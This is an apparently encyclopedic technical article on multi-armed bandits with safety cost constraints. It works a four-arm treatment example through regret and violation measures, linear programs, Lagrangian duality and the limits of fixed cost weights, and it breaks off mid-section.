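# Multi-armed bandits with safety costs: the trade-off between reward and cost, and Lagrangian solutions

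## Bandits in which every arm has a reward and a cost

A constrained bandit is a problem of repeated choice in which every option yields a reward and incurs a cost. The decision maker wants as much reward as possible while keeping the cost within a limit. The problem extends the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error in statistics and machine learning. The cost often represents harm, such as a drug's side effects or the customers an app loses by annoying them. The best behaviour depends heavily on exactly how the limit is defined.

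### The ordinary bandit

The name "multi-armed bandit" comes from a gambler who has to decide which slot machines ("one-armed bandits") to play and how often. The options are called arms. In each round t = 1, …, T, a learner (the person or algorithm choosing) plays one arm and sees a random reward from that arm only. Each arm has a fixed mean reward, which the learner does not know. Herbert Robbins gave the problem its now usual form in 1952.

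Because only the played arm yields information, the learner has to divide its rounds between exploitation (playing the arm that has paid best so far) and exploration (trying the others to learn more about them). A few unlucky draws from a good arm can lead a learner that never explores to abandon it for ever, while a learner that never stops exploring keeps paying for arms it already knows to be poor. Regret measures the loss from both mistakes. If μ* is the highest mean reward and μ(aₜ) the mean of the arm played in round t, the regret after T rounds is

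R(T) = Σₜ [μ* − μ(aₜ)].

Regret is calculated from mean rewards, so it excludes the luck of individual draws. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) count an agent as learning only if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which means its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

A common way to balance the two is to add a margin to each arm's average observed reward. The margin shrinks as the arm is played more, and is large enough that the arm's true mean very probably lies below the sum. This sum is called the arm's upper confidence bound, and the learner plays the arm with the highest one. In UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer introduced in 2002, the margin at round t for an arm with n plays is √(2 ln t / n), for rewards between 0 and 1. At round 1,000, the margin is about 0.37 for an arm with 100 plays and 0.17 for an arm with 500.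 An arm can therefore be chosen because its average reward is high or because the learner knows little about it, and in the second case playing it narrows the margin. The regret of UCB1 grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### A second signal and a limit

In a constrained bandit, every arm has an unknown mean reward and an unknown mean cost, and the learner observes a reward r and a cost c after each play. In one example from *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024), a drug may help with a symptom but should not have too many side effects. In another, a company tunes how its app sends notifications. The reward reflects how much customers engage with the app, and the cost reflects the probability that they tire of the messages and opt out. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit,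 Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026), a supervisor picks one of several ready-made controllers for a drone or a building, runs it for an episode, and then observes its performance and its cost in safety or comfort.

One could instead subtract the cost from the reward and run an ordinary bandit on the difference, but this requires an exchange rate between the two. It is hard to say how many relieved headaches make up for one case of severe nausea. A hospital that could not defend any such rate may still be able to state how often it would accept side effects, and an outsider can check afterwards whether a trial stayed below that limit. A fixed rate also does not determine how much harm the bandit will allow, because that depends on the arms' unknown means. Pandit and colleagues name a safety limit, along with advertising budgets and fairness rules, among the requirements that the objective alone does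 not capture.

One weakness of a limit is that it treats nearly equal costs differently. With a limit of 0.4, a cost of 0.39 is acceptable and a cost of 0.41 is a breach. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, keep the limit but penalise small breaches less than large ones. They reason that slightly more nausea than desired in a few patients may be worth accepting if it helps to find a dose that works for the population.

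### Four arms and three readings of one limit

A small example makes the consequences easy to check by hand.

| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Suppose the arms are four treatments. The reward records whether the treatment helps the patient and the cost records whether it causes a side effect, so the mean of each is a probability. Treatment A helps one patient in five and harms nobody. Treatment D helps nine in ten but causes the side effect in six in ten. Without a limit on cost, the learner should settle on D. Now suppose the mean cost must not exceed a limit τ = 0.4.

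If the limit applies to the average cost, the learner may use a mix (also called a randomised policy), which is a probability distribution from which it draws the arm to play. Half B and half D costs 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 on average, exactly the limit, and earns 0.7. No other mix within the limit earns more. One third A and two thirds D also costs 0.4 but earns only 0.67, and C alone earns 0.6. With a single limit, a mix of at most two arms can always achieve the best reward. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) describes the best fixed mix that meets the constraints in expectation as the standard yardstick in closely related bandit problems.

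If every arm the learner plays must have a mean cost within the limit, the learner cannot play D. The best remaining arm is C, with a reward of 0.6, and mixing arms no longer helps because A and B both have lower rewards than C.

Finally, suppose the limit of 0.4 applies to each single outcome. The cost to one patient is 1 if the side effect occurs and 0 if it does not, so only an arm that never causes the side effect meets the limit. A is the only such arm, so the reward falls to 0.2.

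The best reward is therefore 0.7, 0.6 or 0.2, depending on how the limit is interpreted. Chen and colleagues object to limiting only the average cost in clinical trials because they see no benefit in alternating between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses. Their example has two arms, one with mean reward 1/2 and no cost, the other with mean reward 1 and mean cost 1. Under an average limit of 0.1, the best policy plays the harmful arm in a tenth of all rounds. In a trial of 1,000 patients, about 100 are then certain to be harmed, and the number grows as the trial gets longer. If each arm must be within the limit, the best policy never uses the harmful arm.

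Pacchiano and colleagues, who study both readings, object instead to a limit on every arm played, because it is often so restrictive that the resulting strategy is overly cautious. They add that for a finite set of separate arms, nobody can guarantee such a limit from the first round. Knowing that one arm is safe reveals nothing about the others, so the first try of any other arm could exceed the limit. Which reading is appropriate depends largely on who bears the cost. A company bears the total cost of opt-outs from its app, so a day with few can make up for a day with many, but a patient who receives treatment D gains nothing when the next patient receives a mild dose.

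A separate literature studies the strictest reading, under which the learner must never cause harm. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) model harm as a damage signal that is either 0 or 1. In their "flawless" setting, an arm is unsafe if it has any chance of causing damage. In their "relaxed" setting, it is unsafe only if that probability exceeds a chosen level above zero. With a level of 0.4, the relaxed setting classifies the four arms the same way as the limit on each arm's mean. In the flawless setting, the learner can simply discard an arm the first time it causes damage. An arm with damage probability p lasts 1/p plays on average, so B would last 5 plays, C 2.5 and D about 1.7. The learner would therefore play unsafe arms for at most about nine rounds on average and cause at most three harms. It would probably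 cause some, and Castellano and colleagues accept that unsafe events during learning are unavoidable without prior knowledge of the arms. The requirement never to cause harm therefore applies to what the learner ends up doing, since a learner that starts with no knowledge of the arms cannot meet it while learning.

### Total budgets and floors on reward

Some constraints apply to a whole run rather than to a single round. In *Bandits with Knapsacks*, Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013) give each of d resources a total budget B. Every play yields a reward and consumes some amount of each resource, and the process stops as soon as the total consumption of any resource exceeds its budget. The learner tries to maximize its total reward before then. For example, a retailer may have B items to sell to T customers who arrive one by one. The arms are the possible prices, the reward is the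 revenue, and the resource is the stock.

For the four arms, an average cost limit of 0.4 over 1,000 rounds corresponds to a budget of 400. A learner that plays only D uses up the budget after about 667 rounds and collects a reward of about 600, the same as it would get by playing C throughout. A learner that plays B half the time and D half the time can continue for all 1,000 rounds and collects about 700. Because the budget limits only the total cost, the learner could play D for the first 500 rounds and B for the last 500 and end with the same totals, even though the mean cost would be 0.6 in each of the first 500 rounds.

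Badanidiyuru and colleagues also show that mixing arms can matter much more than it does here. In one example, there are d resources, each with a supply of B, and d arms, each of which earns 1 per play and uses one unit of only its own resource. Playing a single arm earns a total of B, while rotating through all the arms earns dB. Their benchmark is therefore the best policy available to someone who knows all the distributions, rather than the best single arm, and this policy may respond to the remaining supplies.

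Conservative bandits have no separate cost signal. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that wants to try new website designs but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. Arm 0 stands for the existing design, and the learner must keep its cumulative reward above a fixed share of what arm 0 would have earned:

Σₛ₌₁ᵗ Xₛ(aₛ) ≥ (1 − α) Σₛ₌₁ᵗ Xₛ(0), for every t from 1 to T.

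Here Xₛ(a) is the reward of arm a in round s, and α is the tolerated loss, 0.1 in the example. If B is the default among the four arms, the floor rises by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 per round in terms of mean rewards. Each play of B adds 0.05 to the learner's reserve and each play of A removes 0.25, so the learner has to play B five times for each play of A. It can play D in any round, because D earns more than the default and the formula does not include side effects. The floor protects revenue, but it protects patients only if the reward already accounts for harm to them.

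For their stochastic setting, Wu and colleagues state the floor in terms of mean rewards. Two later papers change this constraint. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the floor to the rewards that the learner actually receives, including their random variation. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the floor to hold in every round, so the learner cannot use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset risky trials.

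### Measuring regret and violation

A constrained learner can fail by earning too little or by costing too much, so it needs a measure for each. Let πₜ be the mix that the learner uses in round t, r(πₜ) and c(πₜ) its expected reward and cost, and r* the reward of the best feasible behaviour, that is, the best behaviour within the limit. Then

regret: R(T) = Σₜ [r* − r(πₜ)]

net violation: V(T) = Σₜ [c(πₜ) − τ]

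positive violation: V⁺(T) = Σₜ max{0, c(πₜ) − τ}.

Rounds below the limit offset rounds above it in the net violation but not in the positive violation. Under the positive violation, a learner therefore cannot make up for an unsafe start by playing very cautiously later. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives this as the reason for using the positive violation. The value of r* depends on the reading of the limit. The table below uses the average reading, under which r* = 0.7, and gives the measures for six ways of playing 900 rounds.

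| Behaviour over 900 rounds | Regret | Net violation | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half B, half D, drawn afresh each round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D in strict alternation | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| C throughout | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| A throughout | 450 | −360 | 0 |
| D throughout | −180 | 180 | 180 |
| D for 300 rounds, C for 600 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Strict alternation has a net violation of zero, although half of its rounds break the limit. Pandit and colleagues use the general form of this example to argue for the positive measure. If the cost alternates between ε above the limit and ε below it, the net sum never exceeds ε, but the positive sum grows to εT/2.

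The positive measure can also miss the use of an arm whose cost exceeds the limit. About 450 patients receive treatment D under both the mix in the first row and alternation, but the positive violation is 0 for the mix and 90 for alternation, because the formula averages over the mix before it compares the cost with the limit. Taking the excess for each arm first and then averaging gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per round, or 90 in total, for the mix as well. Pandit and colleagues point out that this is a different and more pessimistic constraint, but it may well be the right one for a drug trial.

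Regret alone can also be misleading. The last row of the table has zero regret because the 300 rounds of D earn 60 more than the benchmark, offsetting the 60 that the learner loses by playing C. Pandit and colleagues therefore also bound a version of regret that counts only the rounds in which the learner earns less than r*. Under this measure, the last row has a regret of 60.

Chen and colleagues combine both failures into one number. Their benchmark is the best single arm within the limit, which is C with reward 0.6, and the loss from each play is the larger of its shortfall in reward and its excess in cost. The loss is 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B, 0 for C and 0.2 for D, whose extra reward does not reduce its loss. A shortfall of 0.1 in reward therefore counts exactly as much as an excess of 0.1 in cost, which brings back an exchange rate of the kind that the limit was supposed to avoid.

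### Where the formalism came from

Researchers studied constraints of this sort in Markov decision processes before applying them to learning problems. In a Markov decision process, each action can also change the situation in which the next choice is made. An ordinary bandit is the special case with only one situation. The constrained version limits the expected totals of quantities other than the main reward. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2012) cites Altman for the result that, when future rewards count for less than present ones, some optimal policy chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities in each situation.

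Denardo and colleagues added constraints to an older kind of bandit, in which each arm is a Markov chain that moves to a new state when played. The decision maker knows all the probabilities and rewards, so there is nothing to learn and the difficulty is computational. They showed that with W constraints, an optimal solution picks one of W + 1 simple priority rules at random at the start and follows it throughout. Each rule is optimal for an unconstrained bandit in which a weighted penalty in the reward replaces each constraint.

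A year later Badanidiyuru and colleagues dropped the assumption of known data. They observed that the bandit literature had no general model for learning under limited supplies, and proposed one called bandits with knapsacks. One of their two algorithms adjusts a price for each resource as it runs and plays the arm that looks most cost-effective at the current prices.

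## The best mix of arms when rewards and costs are known

If the decision maker already knows the mean reward and mean cost of every arm, there is nothing to explore, and finding the best mix is a short calculation. The calculation gives the benchmark r* for measuring regret under an average cost limit, and the weight on cost that Lagrangian methods search for. In this section, the limit always applies to the average cost.

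### The linear program

Let pₐ be the probability with which the mix plays arm a, and let rₐ and cₐ be that arm's mean reward and mean cost. The best mix solves this problem:

maximise Σₐ pₐrₐ

subject to Σₐ pₐcₐ ≤ τ, Σₐ pₐ = 1, and pₐ ≥ 0 for every arm.

This is a linear program because the objective and constraints involve only weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, with fixed weights. Standard software solves it quickly, even with thousands of arms.

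With four arms, a drawing is enough to find the best mix. With cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, A is at (0, 0.2), B at (0.2, 0.5), C at (0.4, 0.6) and D at (0.6, 0.9). A mix of two arms lies on the straight line between their points, and an even mix lies halfway along it. The mixes of all four arms fill the convex hull of the points, which is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them. Here the hull is a parallelogram with B on its upper edge and C on its lower edge. The cost limit is a vertical line at 0.4, and a mix is feasible if it lies on or to the left of that line. The best feasible mix is where the limit meets the upper edge of the hull, halfway between B and D, with a reward of 0.7. C has the same cost as this mix, but its reward is 0.1 lower.

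The upper edge, from A to B to D, is the frontier, which gives the highest reward available at each average cost. C is not on the frontier, so it is not part of the best mix at any cost limit, although it is the best single arm at a limit of 0.4.

Burnetas, Kanavetas and Katehakis (2015), in *Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Policies under a Cost Constraint*, study this program for arms with fixed, known costs. They show that it is enough to check single arms within the limit and pairs with one arm below the limit and one above it. In the example, the candidates are A, B or C played alone, A mixed with D, and B mixed with D. C already uses the whole limit, so mixing it with any amount of D would exceed the limit.

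If all the costs are rational numbers, Burnetas and colleagues replace the random draws with a repeating schedule that uses the arms in the same proportions, ordered so that the average cost so far never exceeds the limit. For the four arms, the schedule alternates between B and D, starting with B. Its running average cost is 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.33, then 0.4 again. With random draws, the first arm is D half the time, and the running average then starts at 0.6, which is above the limit.

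### Why the best mix needs so few arms

A mix of 20% A, 20% B and 60% D has an average cost of 0.4 and an average reward of 0.68. Suppose we move probability to B, taking two parts from A for every part from D. The average cost stays at 0.4 because the cost added by the move from A equals the cost removed by the move from D. The average reward rises steadily until A has no probability left, when the mix is half B and half D and the average reward is 0.7.

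The same argument works for any number m of cost limits. A shift of probability between arms must leave the m average costs and the total probability unchanged, which gives m + 1 conditions. If the mix contains more than m + 1 arms, there are more probabilities than conditions, so such a shift exists. The average reward changes at a constant rate along the shift, so at least one of the two directions does not lower it. Continuing in that direction eventually reduces some arm's probability to zero. Repeating this leaves at most m + 1 arms.

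Badanidiyuru and colleagues get the same number by counting constraints. A linear program has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than constraints that hold with equality, so with d resources some optimal mix uses at most d arms. Time is one of their d resources, so there are d − 1 cost limits.

The result does not depend on the number of arms. *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2023) proves it for possibly infinite sets of actions, where each action is a list of numbers and its mean reward and costs are weighted sums of those numbers. The mean reward and costs of a mix depend only on its average action. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of actions with d coordinates is also the average of a mix of at most d + 1 of them. This reduces the problem to a finite linear program, and the usual counting argument then reduces the number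 of actions needed to m + 1.

Denardo and colleagues have a matching result for arms that change state when played, in which they need W + 1 priority rules for W constraints. A priority rule ranks all the states of all the arms and always plays the arm whose current state ranks highest. With one constraint, the two rules can be identical except for the order of two neighbouring states, but this does not hold in general with more constraints.

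If a hospital tossed a coin once at the start and then gave every patient the same treatment, B or D, the expected cost would still be 0.4, but the average cost in the trial itself would be about 0.2 or about 0.6. Tossing the coin again for each patient has the same expected cost and keeps the average over a long trial close to 0.4.

Adding an arm can change which of the old arms belong in the best mix. At a limit of 0.4, the best mix of A, B and C is C alone, but adding D removes C and brings in B, so comparing the new arm with the best mix of the old ones is not enough. Tang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Pure Exploration for Constrained Best Mixed Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget*, point out this difference from the search for a best single arm. They also have to exclude degenerate cases, in which the solution has fewer non-zero numbers than usual, counting any unused part of a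 limit as one of the numbers. With all four arms, a limit of 0.2 is such a case, because B alone is optimal and uses the whole limit. If B's cost were 0.201, the best mix would need a little A, and if it were 0.199, there would be room for a little D. No finite amount of data could show with certainty which of these cases is true.

### The Lagrangian and the dual function

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price. It adds to the reward of a mix the unused part of the limit, multiplied by a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

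L(p, λ) = Σₐ pₐrₐ + λ(τ − Σₐ pₐcₐ) = Σₐ pₐ(rₐ − λcₐ) + λτ.

A mix below the limit gains from the extra term and a mix above it loses. Once λ is fixed, no constraint on cost remains, and the maximum is easy to find: put all the probability on an arm with the highest penalised score rₐ − λcₐ. The resulting maximum, as a function of λ, is the dual function:

g(λ) = maxₐ(rₐ − λcₐ) + λτ.

For every λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is an upper bound on r*, the best feasible reward. A feasible mix has τ − Σₐ pₐcₐ ≥ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward, and g(λ) is the largest Lagrangian of any mix. The lowest of these upper bounds is the most useful.

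With τ = 0.4, each arm contributes a straight line to g, and g follows whichever line is highest.

| Arm | Its line, rₐ + λ(0.4 − cₐ) | Where it is highest |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 − 0.2λ | λ from 0 to 1 |
| B | 0.5 + 0.2λ | λ from 1 to 1.5 |
| A | 0.2 + 0.4λ | λ from 1.5 upwards |
| C | 0.6 | nowhere |

The function starts at 0.9, falls to its minimum of 0.7 at λ* = 1, and then rises, with a steeper slope after λ = 1.5. This minimum equals the optimal value of the linear program. The equality is called strong duality, and it holds for every linear program that has a feasible solution and a finite optimum.

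The slope of g at any point is τ − cₐ, where a is the arm that is highest there. Where D is highest, the slope is negative because D costs more than the limit, so λ is too low. Where B or A is highest, the slope is positive, so λ is too high. Iterative methods for finding λ* rely on this slope.

Strong duality can also be seen as the freedom to choose the mix and λ in either order. Once the mix is fixed, λ = 0 minimises the Lagrangian if the mix is strictly within the limit, but if the mix is over the limit, raising λ makes the Lagrangian as low as one likes. Maximising this smallest value over mixes therefore gives back the original problem. *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2020) uses the standard result that choosing λ first makes no difference. It measures cost as a fraction of the limit, so λ = 1 here corresponds to λ = 0.4 in that paper.

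Complementary slackness gives two conditions that link the best mix p* to λ*. First, p* only uses arms with the highest penalised score at λ*. At λ = 1 the scores are 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.3 for D, which leaves B and D. Second, λ*(τ − Σₐ p*ₐcₐ) = 0, so if the price is positive, the best mix uses the whole limit. Without this second condition, B alone and D alone would look as good as the even mix, because all three have a Lagrangian of 0.7. Knowing λ* is therefore not enough to find the best mix, and the same problem affects any fixed weight on cost. If the optimum is unique and not degenerate, the converse of the second condition also holds, so a limit that the best mix uses in full has a positive price. *The Symmetry between Arms and Knapsacks* (Li, Sun and Ye, 2021) uses this to separate those limits from the rest.

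### What the price means

λ* is the slope of the frontier at the limit. Between B and D, the frontier rises by 0.4 in reward over 0.4 in cost, so its slope is 1. Raising the limit from 0.40 to 0.41 raises the best reward from 0.70 to 0.71. In a trial of 100 patients, accepting one more case of the side effect allows the treatment to help one more patient on average. A hospital that sets a limit does not have to choose an exchange rate between help and harm, but its limit implies one, and the rate depends on the treatments available.

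The dual program of Burnetas and colleagues gives the same result using lines. Among all straight lines of non-negative slope that pass on or above every arm, it finds the one that is lowest at the cost limit. Here that is the line through B and D, reward = 0.3 + cost, which gives a reward of 0.7 at the limit of 0.4. A proposed mix of two arms cannot be optimal if another arm lies above the line through them. The mix of A and D fails this test because B lies above their line, which has a slope of about 1.17. No arm lies above the line through B and D, so that mix passes.

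In a run of 1,000 rounds with a total cost budget of 400, the intercept of 0.3 is the value of one round, measured in reward. Badanidiyuru and colleagues use such values to show that no strategy can expect to earn more than the linear program allows, even if it adapts to everything that has happened so far. Each round is worth 0.3 and each unit of the cost budget is worth 1, so the rounds and budget are together worth 300 + 400 = 700 at the start. One play of A uses up 0.3 of this value and earns 0.2 on average, B uses 0.5 and earns 0.5, C uses 0.7 and earns 0.6, and D uses 0.9 and earns 0.9. No arm earns more than it uses, so the reward collected so far plus the value of the remaining rounds and budget never rises on average. No strategy can therefore expect to collect more than the initial 700. Choosing B or D with equal probability in every round reaches this figure, apart from a small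 loss if the budget runs out early.

A and C each lose 0.1 per play in this accounting. Sankararaman and Slivkins call this loss the Lagrangian gap of an arm. It generalises the gap in mean reward that determines how hard an ordinary bandit is. Writing Δₐ for the gap, one can split the reward that any mix p loses against the optimum into two parts:

r* − Σₐ pₐrₐ = Σₐ pₐΔₐ + λ*(τ − Σₐ pₐcₐ).

The first part of the loss comes from playing the wrong arms, and the second from leaving some of the cost limit unused. Playing C throughout loses 0.1 per round, all from the first part. Playing B throughout loses 0.2, all from the second part, even though B belongs to the best mix. Playing D throughout gives a loss of −0.2, because D exceeds the cost limit by 0.2 and the price is 1. Li and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for bandits with knapsacks. They stress that people used to ordinary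 bandits, where playing only good arms is enough, can easily overlook the second part.

To find how much reward would be lost without a particular arm, Li and colleagues solve the program again with that arm removed. The gap does not measure this loss. Without B, the best reward falls from 0.7 to 0.67, and without D it falls to 0.6. Removing A or C leaves the best reward at 0.7.

### What happens as the limit moves

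| Limit τ | Best mix | Best reward | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.2 | any value from 1.5 upwards |
| 0.1 | half A, half B | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | B | 0.5 | any value from 1 to 1.5 |
| 0.4 | half B, half D | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.6 | D | 0.9 | any value from 0 to 1 |
| 0.8 | D | 0.9 | 0 |

The Lagrange multiplier never rises as the limit loosens, because the frontier gets flatter to the right, and it changes in jumps. It is 1 for every limit strictly between 0.2 and 0.6, even though D's share of the best mix grows from almost nothing to almost everything over that range. At the corners of the frontier, the best mix is a single arm, and a whole range of multipliers is correct. Above 0.6, the multiplier is zero because D is already within the limit, so loosening it further adds no reward.

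If no mix is feasible, no multiplier λ is optimal. Suppose A is unavailable and the limit is 0.1, so that even B, the remaining arm with the lowest cost, exceeds it. From λ = 1 onwards, the dual function is g(λ) = 0.5 − 0.1λ, which falls without bound as λ grows. An algorithm that raises λ whenever cost exceeds the limit would keep raising it indefinitely. But the problem can be detected as early as λ = 1, where g(λ) = 0.4. A feasible mix could earn at most 0.4, and every remaining arm earns at least 0.5, so no mix is feasible.

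With one limit, checking the arm with the lowest cost is enough to tell whether the limit can be met. Several limits can be impossible to meet together even if each can be met alone. Suppose there are two arms, one that costs 1 in nausea and 0 in fatigue and another that costs 0 in nausea and 1 in fatigue, and each limit is 0.4. Playing only the second arm meets the nausea limit, and playing only the first meets the fatigue limit. But the two costs of any mix add up to 1 and the limits add up to only 0.8, so no mix meets both. Denardo and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that any such conflict can be shown by adding up the constraints with suitable weights, which are equal in this example.

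### Slater's condition and a bound on the price

Slater's condition requires some mix of arms to keep every cost strictly below its limit. It is a standard way to guarantee strong duality in nonlinear convex problems. A linear program does not need it for that, but here the condition also keeps the Lagrange multiplier from being arbitrarily large. In the table, the condition fails only at a limit of 0, where A is the only feasible choice and its cost equals the limit. Every multiplier from 1.5 upwards is then optimal.

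Suppose there is a safe arm with reward r₀ and cost c₀ < τ. Since g is a maximum over all arms, it is at least as large as the safe arm's own line. At λ*, strong duality then gives

r* = g(λ*) ≥ r₀ + λ*(τ − c₀), and therefore λ* ≤ (r* − r₀)/(τ − c₀).

The numerator cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest mean rewards, so λ* is at most the reward range divided by the safety gap. With A as the safe arm, this bound is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, while the true value is 1. The bound with r* is 1.25. With B as the safe arm, the bound with r* is exactly 1, because B and the optimum lie on the same straight segment of the frontier.

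The bound can be much too high when the gap is small. At a limit of 0.01, with A as the safe arm, the reward range divided by the gap is 70, while λ* is 1.5. Someone who knows only the reward range and the safety gap would have to allow for values of λ almost fifty times λ*. A similar ratio, (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) for rewards of at most 1, appears in the analysis by Pacchiano and colleagues of limits that every action must meet. The larger this ratio is, the more optimistic their algorithm's reward estimates have to be.

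*Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2023) caps the price at twice the bound for rewards between 0 and 1, which is 2/(τ − c₀) in the units used here. The factor of two ensures that exceeding the limit pushes the Lagrangian clearly below the optimum. At a price of exactly 1, D alone has a Lagrangian of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, the same as the optimum, even though its cost exceeds the limit by 0.2. At a price of 2, its Lagrangian falls to 0.5. More generally, exceeding the limit by v can raise the reward by at most λ*v above r*, so a price of at least 2λ* makes the penalty at least twice as large as the gain. A mix whose Lagrangian is still close to the optimum at such a price cannot exceed the limit by much. The algorithm needs to know by how much some mix stays below the limit, but not which mix does so.

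## What a fixed weight on cost does to the choice of arm

A designer can fix a weight w on cost in advance, instead of setting a limit, and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the penalised score r − wc. Once its estimates of the means are accurate enough, the algorithm settles on the arm with the highest score. A hospital with an average cost limit of 0.4 would need a weight that makes the algorithm choose B half the time and D the other half.

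### Raising the weight from zero

| Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Best arm | Its mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | D | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | D | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.36 | D | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | B or D | 0.2 or 0.6 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.24 | B | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | A or B | 0 or 0.2 |
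| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | A | 0 |

The best arm changes at weights of 1 and 1.5, as in the dual function. Changing the weight without crossing either value makes no difference to patients. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, still leaves six patients in ten with the side effect. Raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 cuts that to two in ten, but it also cuts the share of patients who benefit from nine in ten to five in ten.

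Trial and error does not solve the problem. Suppose the hospital tries a weight of 0.4 and sees too much harm, tries 1.4 and sees less harm than it would accept, and then keeps testing the midpoint of the remaining range. The weights 0.9, 1.15, 1.025 and 0.9625 close in on 1, but the cost is always either 0.6 or 0.2. The hospital learns which two arms lie on either side of the jump. If it also knows their costs, it can calculate that (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2), or half, of patients should receive D. But this calculation requires the cost limit of 0.4, which the weight was supposed to replace.

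### Arms that no weight selects

C never has the highest score. It beats B only at weights below 0.5, where D scores higher still, and it beats D only at weights above 1.5, where A scores higher. On a plot of reward against cost, we can find the best arm for a weight w by sliding a line of slope w upwards until it is about to leave the hull. The line last touches the hull at a corner of the frontier or, at a few slopes, along a whole edge. C lies below the edge from B to D, so the line always passes C before reaching that corner or edge.

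*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the general theorems. If all the weights are positive, a weighted sum never selects an option when another is better on one measure and no worse on the rest. The converse, that every option no other option beats in this way is the best choice under some weights, requires convexity. Four arms played singly are four separate points, which do not form a convex set, so the converse can fail for them. It fails for C, which no other arm beats but which is not the best choice under any weights.

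No single arm beats C on both reward and cost, because A and B have lower rewards and D has a higher cost. But a mix of 55% B and 45% D does, with a reward of 0.68 and a cost of 0.38. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) describes a learner that drops an arm when confidence bounds show that some mix of arms is better on every measure. In one experiment, three arms have mean outcomes of (0, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) on two measures, and higher is better on both. Neither of the first two arms beats the third on both measures, but playing (0, 1) a third of the time and (0.5, 0) otherwise gives an average of one third on each. The learner dropped (0.25, 0.25) in all 50 runs of 25,000 rounds, after about 12,900 rounds on average. A version that compared arms only in pairs never dropped it and had almost twice the regret.

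Dropping C is right only if the limit applies to the average. If it applies to every arm played, a hospital that had discarded C would have to use B and lose 0.1 in reward per patient. Another formula, the weighted maximum, can find C. It multiplies an arm's shortfall from the highest reward (0.9) by one weight and its excess over the lowest cost (0) by another, then keeps the larger product. The arm with the smallest result is chosen. With a weight of 1.5 on reward and 1 on cost, the results are 1.05 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.6 for D, so C is chosen.

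*Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) uses the weighted maximum to plan paths because a weighted sum cannot find every worthwhile trade-off. *SURF* (2026) reports that on two test problems with non-convex fronts, a weighted sum with evenly spaced weights returned only the two endpoints, while the weighted maximum returned 16 distinct points.

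The same failure occurs when the learner adjusts a continuous quantity and cannot randomise between values. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with one variable x between 0 and π/2, where the aim is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87 and the Lagrange multiplier is about 0.58. If a penalty with fixed weight w replaces the limit, the learner minimises cos x + w sin x instead. The minimum is at π/2 for every weight below 1, where sin x is twice the limit, and at 0 for every weight above 1, where cos x takes its worst value. With w set to the multiplier of 0.58, the penalised objective is 0.58 at π/2, 1 at 0 and 1.15 at π/6. The correct solution therefore maximises the function that the learner is trying to minimise.

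### Why the right multiplier does not give the right mix

When mixing is possible, no mix has a higher penalised score at λ* than the best mix, which might suggest that a designer should use λ* as the weight. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) examines this idea because it bears on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. If this is right, some suitable reward should be able to replace a limit on cost, and λ* seems to provide a way to construct it.

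A constrained problem is equivalent to a game in which one player chooses the policy to raise the Lagrangian and the other chooses the multiplier to lower it. A best policy and λ* solve this game, so no policy has a higher Lagrangian at λ* than the best policy. With λ* fixed, the Lagrangian is the expected total of a single combined reward, plus a constant. It therefore seems enough to calculate λ* once and then maximise the combined reward by ordinary methods.

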